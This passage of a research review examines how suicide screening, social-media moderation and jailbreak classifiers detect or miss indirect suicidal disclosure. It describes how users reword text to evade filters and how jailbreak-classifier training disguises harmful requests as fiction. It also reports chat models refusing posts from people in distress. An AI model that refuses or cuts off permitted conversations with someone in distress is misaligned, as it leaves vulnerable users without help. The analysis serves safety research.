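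*Depression and suicidal ideation among individuals with type-2 diabetes mellitus*, a study in a poor district of Karachi, used a shorter screen that shows how such questions distinguish people who might seem alike from a single hint. Of 152 people with depression, 54 said they had wished they were dead in the past few weeks, 31 had thought about killing themselves in the past week, and 23 were having such thoughts at that moment.

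A single question does this less well. In *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, 332 people answered no when asked whether they had ever seriously thought about killing themselves. The researchers then showed all participants a list of more specific thoughts. Eleven of those who had said no reported having thought "I should kill myself", and another 35 had thought "maybe I should kill myself". More than a third reported, at most, passive thoughts such as wishing they were dead. Of those who had said yes, 8.8% were also misclassified, because they reported nothing stronger than passive thoughts. People evidently understand "seriously" in different ways. The question covered participants' whole lives, so these figures do not show how many were suicidal at the time.

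Stepped questions don't reliably predict later suicide attempts. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* cites a comparison in which the Columbia scale and three other common instruments all had AUCs of 0.67 or lower for later attempts. But a severity grade can still guide the response. Teismann and colleagues compare this to chest pain, which doctors investigate and treat according to how serious it looks, without first estimating who will die. They add that severity alone doesn't explain what is driving the crisis and would be a poor basis for drastic measures such as involuntary hospitalisation.

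### How wording tilts the answer

The wording of a yes/no question always favours one answer. "Any thoughts of harming yourself?" favours a "no", because English speakers normally use "any" this way when they expect a negative answer. "You don't have thoughts of harming yourself?" favours a "no" even more strongly, while "Are you feeling suicidal?" favours a "yes". In the filmed clinics, 62 of the psychiatrists' 83 questions favoured a "no".

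| How the psychiatrist phrased the question | Patient said no | Patient said yes | Patient gave a narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inviting no (62 questions) | 41 (66%) | 6 (10%) | 15 (24%) |
| Inviting yes (21 questions) | 9 (43%) | 8 (38%) | 4 (19%) |

After a no, the psychiatrist moved on to another topic. The phrasing could therefore decide whether a patient received any further assessment.

The difference was larger in an English emergency department, where McCabe and colleagues filmed 46 assessments of people who had come in with suicidal thoughts or after harming themselves. Patients disclosed thoughts or plans of self-harm in response to 2 of 26 questions that invited a no, and 12 of 20 that invited a yes (60%, though the paper reports 65%). When patients denied a problem after a question that invited a no, about a third showed several signs of disengagement, such as looking away or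 speaking in a flat voice.

Wording may not account for the whole gap, because nobody assigned the questions at random and clinicians may say "any" to patients who already seem better. The psychiatric study found no sign of this, since psychiatrists were not significantly more likely to use a question that invited a yes with patients who had more severe suicidal thoughts. Both papers cite a randomised trial in which doctors asked about "some" or "any" other concerns, and asking about "some" brought out significantly more of them. That trial was not about suicide, but it makes an effect of wording more plausible. Both samples are narrow. Nine in ten of the psychiatric patients had a diagnosis of schizophrenia, and the emergency study covered a single hospital.

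Emergency clinicians also limited patients' answers by asking about a short period, such as "overnight", or about whether they would harm themselves if they went home. A patient who wanted to leave could easily work out which answer would help. Others could not honestly promise to be safe. One man said he would like to say no but didn't think he could guarantee it. Open questions, which began with words such as "how" or "what", drew longer answers in which patients often described conflicting feelings. Clinicians started with an open question in only 9 of 55 cases.

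### Does asking do harm?

Many professionals believe that asking about suicide can make a person more suicidal, according to research cited in the 2017 paper on psychiatric clinics. Reviews of the evidence do not support this. In a 2014 review by Dazzi and colleagues, none of the studies found a significant increase in suicidal thoughts after people were asked about them. DeCou and Schumann's 2018 meta-analysis also found no significant harm from assessment. An average effect near zero doesn't rule out distress in a few people, but that possibility is a weak reason to avoid the subject when someone has hinted at it.

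Teismann and colleagues write that many suicidal patients want to talk about their thoughts in detail. They cite an early study in which patients who told the story of their crisis had a larger drop in suicidal thoughts than patients who went through a standard risk assessment. They also report that an Australian mental health service had 35% fewer repeat presentations for suicide attempts after it replaced risk categories with assessments of severity and need. The service changed more than its questions, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of better questioning alone.

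### When a machine asks

Some of this evidence should carry over to an AI assistant. The bias in "any thoughts of suicide?" comes from ordinary English, so it probably affects readers as well as listeners. A developer can also correct a model's wording more easily than the habits of hundreds of psychiatrists. Nock and colleagues cite research showing that patients often disclose sensitive information more readily to a computer than to a clinician. The 2017 paper also cites a study in which patients played down their suicidal thoughts to clinicians compared with what they reported on questionnaires.

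A chatbot conversation is more like a questionnaire than an interview, but the comparison is imperfect. The patients in these studies had come to a clinic or hospital and knew why someone was asking. A person who has just sent an assistant two sentences about Mara may not expect the question. If they wrote the lines as fiction so that they could deny what they meant, a blunt question may lead them to deny it. The assistant also can't see them look at the floor, and it can't arrange care as an emergency department can.

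Like the patient who wants to go home, a user in crisis who is trying to get past a safeguard has a reason to say no if they suspect that a yes will make the assistant withhold information. A denial is therefore weaker evidence after a refusal than before one. An unexpected question from an AI system also differs from a medical assessment or a research survey, so the research on harm doesn't settle whether it is as safe as a clinician's question.

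### Looking for signs in the language

Some researchers have tried to detect suicidal thoughts without relying on the answer to a direct question. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Suicidal Ideation in Clinical Interviews for Depression*, recorded interviews with 305 Cantonese speakers in Hong Kong, of whom 197 had a history of depression. Software sorted the participants' words into categories, such as anger words and verbs, and a machine-learning model looked for patterns. Apart from the suicide question itself, the model identified the high-risk group most accurately from answers to a single question about worries over physical health, with an AUC of 0.76.

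Only 13 people were in that group. The model found nine of them, a sensitivity of 69%, but with so few cases the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. Specificity was 70%, which implies around 88 false alarms among the other 292 participants, so only about one flag in eleven was correct. Li and colleagues also tried the answers to every question in the interview, and the best of many results in a small sample tends to look worse in the next sample. The model did about as well when they left out people with no history of depression, which suggests that it was not just separating depressed people from healthy ones. These results can justify a larger study, but the sample is too small to set a threshold for use with patients.

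The study's definition of a true case is a bigger problem for anyone interested in indirect disclosure. The researchers classed participants as high-risk based on their answers when an interviewer asked about suicide. The paper describes the model as working without disclosure because it didn't see those answers, but everyone it was meant to find had disclosed. The study counted participants who hid suicidal thoughts as non-suicidal, so it would have recorded a false alarm if the model had flagged one of them.

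Grimland, Liberman and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for suicide risk detection*, used far more data, from 17,564 Hebrew chats with an Israeli crisis helpline. According to the volunteers who answered them, 3,097 of the chats contained explicit suicidal thoughts. The researchers counted phrases connected with 20 themes, including hopelessness, loneliness and past attempts. Their model had an AUC of 0.85 and 73% of its flags were correct, but it found only 48% of the chats with suicidal thoughts. Past attempts and hopelessness were the strongest signs. Several signs became more informative as the conversation went on, which is a reason to score whole conversations as well as single messages.

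These two studies also give a rough human standard for recognising suicidal thoughts. Both report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. In Hong Kong, two researchers rated the answers to the direct suicide question, and kappa was 0.92. For the helpline, three psychologists reviewed 600 chats without knowing the volunteers' labels, and kappa was 0.73. The figures are not strictly comparable because the raters used different categories. Even specialists reading whole conversations for explicit statements sometimes disagreed, and hints would presumably be harder to judge.

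The helpline study has the same limitation as the Hong Kong one. Grimland and colleagues labeled a chat as at risk only if the person stated suicidal thoughts directly. Someone who wrote for 40 minutes about being a burden but never mentioned death would have been labeled not at risk, and a model trained on those labels would have learned not to flag such people.

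## What has social media moderation shown about coded language?

The model in the Israeli helpline study was trained to find explicit statements, but people on social media often have a reason to avoid plain words. Platforms such as Instagram and TikTok hide or remove posts that contain certain terms, and users who want to keep talking about their condition respell or replace them. Moderation can therefore produce coded language, so using it is weak evidence of bad intent.

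### How a blocked word becomes a code

The cycle starts when a platform blocks searches for a term it has decided attracts harmful posts. People who used the term to find one another then add a letter or switch to an unrelated word. A filter that matches the old spelling misses their new posts, which no longer trigger any warning or helpline link that came with the old term. If the platform blocks the new spelling too, users change it again. Meanwhile, the substitute spreads to people outside the original group, who may use it as a joke or because others do. The platform must then choose between filtering the substitute, which catches many people who are not in distress, and missing those who are.

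*Thyghgapp* (Chancellor et al., 2016) examined 2.5 million Instagram posts made between 2011 and 2014 in communities that promote eating disorders. After Instagram banned searches for several of these communities' hashtags and put warnings on others, users coined variant spellings. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), posts under the variants discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider eating-disorder community.

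This comparison alone can't show that banning words makes things worse, as the university claimed in its headline. People who were less unwell may have stopped posting when the usual tags disappeared, leaving the most unwell posting under new spellings. Either way, the filter no longer caught posts from the people most likely to need help. Chancellor suggested keeping the tags searchable, showing links to help organisations to anyone who selected one, and offering recovery-related search terms. Like a crisis banner, these measures give users less reason to change the spelling.

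*Secret Society 123* (Moreno, Ton and colleagues, 2016) found a similar pattern for self-harm. Instagram blocked searches for the plain hashtag at the time, according to the systematic review *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs*. The researchers searched for a variant with extra letters and examined the other tags on 201 public posts. They identified ten ambiguous tags, only about a third of which triggered a content warning. Some of the tags were misspellings, and others were everyday words with no obvious connection to self-harm, which a platform can't block without also blocking unrelated posts.

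According to the review, search results for a tag covering the wider self-harm and mental illness community rose from about 900,000 to more than 1.5 million over 150 days. This doesn't show that the block caused the increase, since growth in Instagram's use would also have raised the number. An Instagram spokesperson quoted in KNKX's *Teens who self harm are using secret hashtags* said the platform removed posts celebrating self-harm when other users reported them. But if only members of a community can understand its tags, few outsiders will see the posts and report them.

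*Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (Flow, 2018) reports that some people posting about eating disorders later began to avoid hashtags and other textual clues. A text filter has almost nothing to detect in such posts, however long its list of terms.

### Why people use codes

People call these substitutions "algospeak" when they are meant to get past automated moderation. "Unalive" is a well-known example. In an interview with Yates (2024), *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*, the anthropologist Kendra Calhoun calls this "linguistic self-censorship". Calhoun and a co-author had reported that TikTok sometimes deletes or suppresses posts that mention contentious subjects.

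Many of these posts are harmless. In *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023) interviewed users and found that they used algospeak to avoid unjust penalties for posting about benign subjects that TikTok seemed not to want. This helped, but it often made it harder to create good content.

Users also avoid words that platforms may never have blocked. The Star's *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) notes that someone whose video does poorly can't tell whether an algorithm suppressed it or it was just bad. This uncertainty has led to widespread self-censorship, and some users avoid certain topics altogether. An opinion piece in a student newspaper, The DePaulia's *Dodging the algorithm*, describes how "unalive" has passed into everyday conversation, where there is no filter to avoid, and its writer had used such words without noticing.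 Once a word is used this way, it shows only that the speaker has spent time online.

Codes also have social uses. *Inside the world of non-suicidal self-injury e-communities* describes research on slang in self-harm communities on Tumblr. The researchers suspected that the slang helped keep the activity secret, but slang in general also strengthens a group's identity and helps newcomers gain acceptance. A person may therefore use a code because it makes them feel understood, and would keep using it even without filters.

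*Digital mental health and hidden support*, a study of self-injury communities on TikTok, found that much of the language was indirect even when it wasn't coded. Only 25.8% of post titles referred to the poster's own experience, and 82.2% did not mention mental illness. Users often wrote in the second or third person, as the sender of the line about Mara does. None of the posts carried a sensitive-content notice from TikTok. The study suggests that indirect wording may be the reason, but it is also possible that TikTok attaches few such notices or that it removed the plainer posts before the researchers collected them.

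However, coded posts are not always benign. *Self-Harm and Suicide-Related Content on TikTok* found implicit references in many videos that glamorised self-harm, including some in which people worried that their injuries were not serious enough. So the same kind of veiled reference can appear in both pleas for support and posts that might harm readers.

Algospeak resembles adversarial evasion in that the writer wants a filter to miss something. But in adversarial evasion the writer is disguising a request, and someone who writes that they felt like "unaliving" themselves last winter may not be requesting anything. They are trying to get past a filter that treats talking about suicide as promoting it.

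### Jokes read as risk, and risk read as a joke

A filter that looks for explicit words about suicide also flags harmless posts, because people use those words about trivial things. Burnap, Colombo and colleagues (2017) gave flippant references to suicide their own class in *Multi-class machine classification of suicide-related communication on Twitter*. The other six classes were possible suicidal intent, news reports, memorials, campaigning, information or support, and everything else.

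The researchers compiled 62 phrases that suggested suicidal intent and collected tweets that contained them or named people whose suicides had been in the news. At least four people labelled each tweet in a sample, and the researchers trained their classifier on 816 tweets where at least three-quarters of the labellers agreed. The best version recognised 58 of 78 tweets with possible suicidal intent. It mistook 15 of the other 20 for flippant remarks.

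They then applied the classifier to a year of tweets that contained the phrases and appeared to come from England, almost 1.9 million in total. It labelled 48% as flippant and 5.7% as possible suicidal intent, or about eight flippant tweets for every worrying one. In many of the flippant tweets, people said they wanted to die because of a television programme or because a shop had run out of their favourite crisps.

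These figures probably make the task look easier than it is. When the researchers had people label 2,000 tweets from the year's collection, three out of four labellers agreed on only 1,121. Leaving out the disputed tweets gives a cleaner test, but it removes those that might be either a joke or a disclosure. People who disguise distress as humour are especially likely to write such tweets.

Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Casual From Critical*, studied private messages, which are closer to a conversation with an AI assistant. People in the United States aged 13 to 21 donated their Instagram conversations, of which 1,224, from 151 participants, concerned self-harm or suicide. The researchers divided these into shorter exchanges and labelled each as the writer's own disclosure, talk about someone else, or hyperbole. They then tested whether DistilBERT, a small language model,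 could assign the same labels, first from single messages and then from exchanges of 15 to 20 messages.

| Kind of language | Sensitivity, single message | Sensitivity, whole exchange | Positive predictive value, single message | Positive predictive value, whole exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer's own self-harm or suicidal thoughts | 73% | 79% | 86% | 83% |
| Someone else's | 78% | 95% | 86% | 90% |
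| Jokes and exaggeration | 97% | 94% | 90% | 94% |

Context raised overall accuracy only from 89% to 91%, and helped most in recognising talk about other people. Even with the whole exchange, the model missed about one in five of the writers' own disclosures, and slightly more of its flags for such disclosures were wrong. A larger and newer model might do better.

Of 83 misclassified cases, 39 were personal disclosures that the model labeled as hyperbole, the more dangerous error, and 15 were hyperbole that it labeled as disclosures. The researchers think the model tended to label alarming statements as hyperbole because exaggeration is so common among young people. A friend's reply often made the meaning clear. In one exchange, the model changed its label from hyperbole to disclosure when it was given a reply in which the friend pleaded with the writer not to do it. In another, laughter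 and an explanation about food showed that nobody had hurt themselves.

The model was also 99% accurate on the simpler task of detecting whether a message concerned self-harm or suicide at all. When Qadir and colleagues removed the associated keywords, accuracy fell to 88%, but sensitivity was still 95%. This is encouraging for detecting coded language, although deleting a word is an easier test than replacing it with a misleading one. As with the adolescents' keyboard entries, researchers rather than the writers decided what counted as a joke.

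### Facebook's use of friends' comments

Facebook faced the same problem on a much larger scale. It had long let users report posts that worried them, and in 2017 it began using machine learning to find posts that users had not reported quickly enough or at all. *Under the hood suicide prevention tools powered by AI* (2018) describes Facebook's first attempt, which used keywords and phrases chosen with experts. That approach failed because people use the same words in different contexts. For example, someone might say they have so much homework they want to kill themselves.

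Most Facebook posts have nothing to do with suicide, so training on them did little to help Facebook's suicide-risk classifier tell jokes from disclosures. Card (2018), in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention*, says the breakthrough was using, as negative examples, a smaller set of posts that users had reported as possibly suicidal but that trained reviewers had judged not to show a risk. Many were jokes about homework, and training on them made the classifier much better at making that distinction.

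The system had separate classifiers for the post and for the comments below it. Worried questions such as "Are you OK?" suggested that friends took a post seriously. On the posts that reviewers considered most urgent, people tended to ask where the writer was or whether anyone had heard from them, while on less urgent posts they tended to offer to talk at any time. Another model combined these scores with details such as the time and day of the week, and sent high-scoring posts to human reviewers. The reviewers decided whether to show the writer sources of support or, if the danger seemed imminent, to contact local authorities.

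Facebook called friends' reports and comments its strongest signal. This makes sense because a friend may know that the writer has just lost a job or never jokes about death. So the system depended partly on the writer having friends who noticed and replied. It had less evidence when a post drew no comments, and the earlier interviews with bereaved people suggest that friends often miss indirect remarks or laugh them off.

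An audience can also respond cruelly. *Case study of posts before and after a suicide* (Westerlund, Hadlaczky and Wasserman, 2015) examined replies to someone who had plainly stated their intention to die by suicide on an internet forum. Nine of the 21 replies encouraged the person or challenged them to prove they were serious. A system that looks for worried comments could underestimate the danger to someone who receives replies like these.

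Card reports that Facebook had worked with first responders on more than 1,000 wellness checks since the detection efforts began. The system did lead to action, but this figure doesn't show how many of the people were in danger or whether the visits helped them. Neither of Facebook's two accounts gives the classifier's sensitivity or specificity. The company told MPR News (*Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk*, 2018) that releasing too much detail might let people "play games with the system". Withholding detail is a normal precaution against adversaries, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the system serves people in distress.

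A critic in the same report worried that fear of a police visit would make people speak less openly. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* (2019), a law journal article, warned of unnecessary involuntary confinement, violent encounters with police and higher suicide risk. These were possible harms rather than measured ones, but fear of being detained or reported already keeps some people from confiding in a clinician.

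### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans Radar, a free Twitter app, sent alerts to other users instead of trained reviewers. Samaritans, a British charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline, launched it on 29 October 2014. Anyone who signed up received an email when an account they followed posted a phrase from a list, such as "I hate myself". The email linked to the tweet and to advice on offering support. Samaritans wanted to give people a second chance to see a friend's tweet they might have missed.

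The app scanned people's tweets without their consent, and nobody told them when a follower signed up. According to Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter* (2016), people had to ask the charity to exclude them, and at first only organisations could do so. The charity argued that subscribers could already see the tweets. But an email alert could draw attention to a tweet that might otherwise have reached almost nobody, such as one sent at three in the morning to a few followers. Critics pointed out that a follower who was a stalker or a bully could use the alerts to learn when the writer was most vulnerable.

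The app also treated any negative remark as a cry for help, although many people with mental health problems used Twitter just to express how they felt. Some said they would now have to censor themselves. The BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* reports that people mocked the false alarms, and that a data protection expert thought the charity had not properly assessed the app's effect on privacy.

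The research behind the app also gave reason for caution. Its phrases drew on work by Jonathan Scourfield at Cardiff University, who later co-authored research with Burnap. Samaritans also cited a 2013 study that linked tweets from people judged to be at risk with suicide rates. Burnap and colleagues studied a year of tweets that covered the app's launch and found almost no correlation between the daily number of tweets suggesting suicidal intent and the daily number of suicides in England and Wales. An individual tweet could still be a sign of distress, but these results didn't justify treating a phrase match as one.

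Samaritans suspended the app after nine days, apologised, and closed it permanently in March 2015, deleting all its data. The charity then spent six months consulting the public and experts about online support. Nine days was too short to show whether people censored themselves, so that objection is based on what users said they would do. The objection about bullies doesn't depend on users' predictions, because anyone could sign up to monitor the accounts they followed.

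### What the platforms do now

*Suicide prevention*, a current page from Facebook's parent company, Meta, describes technology that still looks for telling phrases and comments of concern. Software also prioritizes reported posts, videos and livestreams for human reviewers, who can contact emergency services. According to Good Morning America, Meta made more than 19,000 emergency referrals from Facebook and Instagram worldwide in 2025.

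Meta has also made self-harm content harder to find in searches, while still letting users connect with others to support their recovery. Its policy now bans fictional self-harm and suicide content such as memes and illustrations, according to Meta's *Working with experts around the world to support our global community*. Someone who draws a suicidal character because they can't talk about themselves may therefore have the post removed. Meta says its classifiers for eating-disorder content can send support resources to the person who posted it, which at least allows a response to the person as well as the post.

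Alerts to third parties have returned in a narrower form. Instagram now notifies supervising parents if a teenager repeatedly searches for terms related to suicide or self-harm within a short period. These alerts have reached the EU, Brazil and India, according to Digital Watch's *Meta expands AI-powered teen safety protections across its platforms*. In July 2026 Meta extended them to teenagers' conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, first in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada (Jha, 2026, *Meta rolls out parental alerts for teens’ suicide and self-harm conversations*). The chatbot already pointed teenagers to crisis helplines and encouraged them to talk to an adult, according to Engadget's *Meta will alert parents if their teens discuss self harm*.

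Unlike Radar, Meta has a person review each flagged conversation before anyone receives an alert, and only a supervising parent can receive one. When a teenager's intent is unclear, the company says it will "err on the side of caution", which presumably means alerting the parent. That may not be cautious if the parent is part of the teenager's problem.

### What carries over to a private chat

Someone who types "unalive" to an AI assistant may have picked up the habit on TikTok, or may expect the assistant to refuse if they use the plain word. Neither explanation suggests that they want forbidden information, so a classifier has little reason to treat the word as more suspicious or less serious than "suicide". Current language models should recognise such a common substitute, so they are less likely than a keyword filter to miss what the user means. Tags used by a small community are harder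 to recognise, and a private code one user invented is harder still.

An AI assistant could still start the same cycle. If every mention of suicide brings a refusal or a call to a parent, users will learn to avoid the word. They may learn faster than on TikTok, where nobody knows why a post failed. A chatbot replies within seconds, and the user can immediately try another wording. Those attempts would look like an attack to a classifier built to detect evasion, even if the user only wanted to keep talking.

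The most important evidence missing from a chat with an assistant is the response of friends. In the Instagram messages, a friend's alarm or laughter often showed what the writer meant, and on Facebook friends supplied both the strongest signal and many of the training examples. In a chat with an assistant, only the assistant responds, and its replies are not independent evidence. If it mistakes a disclosure for a joke and jokes back, the exchange looks light-hearted, and a classifier given the whole conversation may make the same error. The user's next message is better evidence, especially if the assistant has asked what they meant. A record of the user's past writing may also help, if the service keeps one.

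Facebook's lesson about training examples should carry over more easily. Millions of conversations about recipes teach a classifier little about the boundary between fiction and disclosure. It needs examples that resemble disclosures but that reviewers have judged harmless, such as novelists' scenes and dark humour, just as Facebook's classifier needed the homework jokes. But chatbot developers don't get reports from users' friends that would help locate these examples, and people would have to read private conversations to find them.

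The case for removing content is weaker in a private chat. A graphic or glamorising post on a public feed may harm thousands of readers, which gives a platform a reason to ban even fiction. A scene written with an assistant has one reader unless the user publishes it. The assistant still has good reason to withhold information that could help that reader hurt themselves, but much less reason to refuse the story.

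Privacy objections, by contrast, are stronger for private chats. Radar scanned tweets that anyone could read, and people still felt watched. An alert from a private chat may bring help to someone whose distress no friend would have noticed, but it also passes on something the user may have told nobody else.

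## Why do classifiers built against jailbreaks miss or misread indirect distress?

Facebook's classifier improved when its engineers chose better training examples. Classifiers built against jailbreaks depend just as heavily on their examples, but developers choose those examples to help detect attempts to make an AI model produce something forbidden. A person who hints at suicidal thoughts often wants nothing forbidden, yet may write in a way that resembles a jailbreak attempt.

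### From a written policy to a blocked reply

Developers start with a written policy that sorts harmful content into categories. OpenAI's moderation service, which other companies can use to screen what their users and models write, has three categories for self-harm. "Self-harm" covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts it. "Self-harm/intent" covers statements by people that they are harming themselves or intend to. "Self-harm/instructions" covers content that encourages self-harm or gives advice on how to do it. In all three, self-harm includes suicide.

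Llama Guard, Meta's family of freely downloadable safety classifiers, has a single category for self-harm. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first version, a language model that checks both users' prompts and assistants' responses. The default policy of the latest version, Llama Guard 4, forbids AI models from creating content that "enables, encourages, or excuses" intentional self-harm (Meta, *Model Cards & Prompt formats*).

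Anthropic bases its constitutional classifiers on a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) and a 2026 successor apply the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Neither paper covers self-harm, but both describe in unusual detail how a company builds a classifier against jailbreaks.

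Developers of a traditional classifier next gather thousands of safe and unsafe examples and train it on those without the policy itself, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). The classifier has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists real data with identifying details removed, expert labels and synthetic examples among the sources for its moderation model.

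Sharma and colleagues generated their examples with a language model that was not trained to refuse requests. It wrote requests across the constitution's categories, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Software translated and paraphrased this material and applied known jailbreak techniques to it, so that the same request appeared in many forms. Another step generated new attacks. The researchers also trained the classifier to block users who try to set up coded communication with the model, and added harmless requests to reduce false alarms.

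The trained classifier turns each message into a score. Llama Guard's answer begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* explains that the probability of "unsafe" at that point serves as the score. OpenAI's service returns a score from 0 to 1 for every category and an overall true-or-false "flagged" value.

A threshold then turns the score into a decision. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set theirs at the level where a classifier would block 0.1% of the chats in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. To save computing power, they ran a lightweight classifier on all traffic and sent about 10% of it to a more accurate one. Their final version flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

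The last step is acting on the classifier's result. Anthropic's weapons classifiers stop the reply, while its suicide and self-harm classifier shows a banner. OpenAI lets developers who use its moderation service choose the action, and advises them to treat scores as signals rather than automatic decisions to block.

### When nothing forbidden is asked for

Suppose a user writes, "I've put a name in each of my books so everyone knows which one is theirs. What's the neatest way to wrap them?" The user may be moving abroad, or they may be saying goodbye. Relatives of the Dutch girls later saw the many presents the girls had bought as a farewell.

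This message fits none of the self-harm categories. Advice on wrapping books doesn't enable or encourage self-harm, and the user hasn't expressed any intention to hurt themselves. Any similar messages in the training data are labeled "safe". The score is therefore close to zero, below every threshold, and the assistant explains how to fold the corners without acknowledging that the user may be in distress. This happens even though every part of the system has worked as its developers intended.

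Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because a threshold low enough to catch the message about books would also catch many messages from people wrapping presents. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked, usually because the classifier rated its severity too low, and said it was adjusting its thresholds. That fix makes sense when the policy covers the content and only the score is wrong.

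### Fiction about death

Another user writes, "Continue my story. Mara has decided that tonight is her last night. She rings her sister and they talk about the weather." The assistant could write this phone call without revealing anything dangerous.

The problem starts with the training examples. A developer who wants to stop jailbreaks will disguise many harmful requests as fiction and label them all harmful. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 training examples that combine a story with suicide are disguised requests for dangerous information. A classifier that fits those examples well will give Mara's phone call a score of around 0.9, unless something else in the message lowers it. In real use, perhaps only one such story in a hundred hides a request like that. The system still blocks the reply, and a person who was talking about themselves through Mara gets a refusal.

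A low overall refusal rate can hide this problem. If one conversation in a thousand involved fiction about suicide, a classifier that blocked half of those conversations and nothing else would have a refusal rate of only 0.05%.

The published constitutional classifiers concern weapons, so their results don't show how often this happens with stories about suicide. The closest evidence comes from chat models, which can refuse requests without a separate classifier. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on social media posts about suicide and self-harm, drawn from three collections. Phi-4-mini, a small model, refused or otherwise failed to engage with 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the collection. Llama-3.1-8B did so with 10% to 19%, and most of the other models almost always engaged.

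The researchers then looked for the cause inside the models. Using no examples about suicide or self-harm, they identified a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. In the two models that refused most, the same pattern predicted which posts the model would refuse, with an AUC between 0.73 and 0.93. Further experiments indicated that the pattern helped cause the refusals.

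This shows that a general mechanism for refusing dangerous requests can also stop a model from answering someone in distress, though Goel and colleagues caution that it doesn't prove the models interpret a disclosure as a harmful request. The other models' low refusal rates suggest that developers can avoid such refusals, at least when the distress is fairly explicit.

### Distress detected, conversation stopped

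A third user writes, "I keep wishing I could go to sleep and not wake up. I haven't told anyone." Suppose OpenAI's moderation model gives this a high self-harm score and flags the message. If the app's developer has chosen to block all flagged messages, the user sees an error message or a stock refusal. The classifier has detected the distress, but the app has cut off the only conversation in which the user has mentioned it.

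This mistake is easy to make because the overall flag is the same for a disclosure as for a request for instructions. To treat them differently, a developer has to look at the separate category scores. Llama Guard 4 gives less detail. It returns either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by a category code, and both kinds of message would get the self-harm code.

The default policy for the first Llama Guard, also in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, required assistants to offer health resources to people who express or imply a wish to harm themselves. The word "imply" covered indirect disclosure. But the policy also forbade any other information or advice, so an assistant that helped such a person write to a friend would have broken it. The default policy for Llama Guard 4 contains neither rule, so neither a supportive reply nor ignoring the person counts as a violation.

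Telling a chat model that a user is in distress doesn't ensure a good reply either. When Goel and colleagues labelled the posts as expressing suicidal thoughts or related themes, the models refused less often. But on the collection from Reddit, the share of replies with at least one problem rose significantly for four of the eight models and fell significantly for none. For GPT-4o mini, it rose from 39% to 57%. The problems included inaccurate information, such as irrelevant support services. Another AI model judged the replies, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Instructions written with clinicians improved the replies much more than labels did, which suggests that the models lacked guidance on how to use the information.

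### One score for two probabilities

These failures have a common cause. A system needs to know both the probability that the writer is seeking harmful content, *h*, and the probability that the writer is in distress, *d*, given the message and any available earlier conversation. A classifier with one score instead estimates *v*, the probability that the message violates the policy, so what it measures depends on what the policy covers.

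If the policy covers only requests for harmful content, *v* is equal to *h* and leaves *d* out. If it also covers people who express distress, *v* is the probability that at least one of the two conditions holds:

*v* = *h* + *d* − *b*

Here *b* is the probability that both hold. The formula subtracts it because adding *h* and *d* counts it twice. Very different messages can have the same score under this formula, as in this invented example.

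| Message | Seeking harmful content (*h*) | In distress (*d*) | Both (*b*) | Violation score (*v*) | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request for dangerous details, supposedly for a thriller | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.65 | Withhold the details and help with the scene |
| "I can't carry this any further" | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.65 | Keep talking and ask what the person means |

If the system refuses every message that scores above 0.5, it withholds the dangerous details but also turns away the person who can't carry on. With a threshold of 0.7, that person gets a reply, but the first user gets the details. No threshold gives the right response to both users, even though the scores in the example are exactly right.

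If the policy covers only requests for harmful content, the two scores become 0.60 and 0.03. The system can then withhold the details from the first user, but it does not flag the second. Such a narrow policy tends to miss distress, but expanding it to cover distress risks blocking people who need a reply.

With separate estimates of *h* and *d*, the system could decide separately whether to withhold something and whether to respond to the person's distress. Each decision could have its own threshold, since a mistake in one has different consequences from a mistake in the other.

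Accurate scores for the probability that a writer is seeking harmful content (*h*) and the probability that they are in distress (*d*) don't determine the probability of both (*b*). If *h* and *d* are both 0.5, *b* could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. At 0, the writer is either seeking harmful content or in distress, but not both. At 0.5, there is an even chance that the writer is in crisis and looking for information they could use to hurt themselves. That combination is the most dangerous, so it needs its own estimate.

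Data from a moderation service also show that harmful content is different from danger to the writer. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) collected 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. A psychiatrist graded each post on a four-level scale, from a passing mention of suicide to an attempt or immediate danger. OpenAI's moderation score for self-harm instructions hardly varied with severity, which makes sense because a person can be in great danger without giving or seeking instructions.

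The general self-harm score followed severity more closely, but not closely enough to grade it well. When Krishnan and colleagues combined OpenAI's scores and converted them into the four levels, 21 of the 54 posts expressing passive ideation or serious distress were placed in the most severe one. They chose the cut-offs by hand, so a better conversion might reduce the errors, and nearly all the labels came from one psychiatrist. Still, the result shows the risk of treating a policy score as a measure of how urgently someone needs help.

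### Harmless examples that look like attacks

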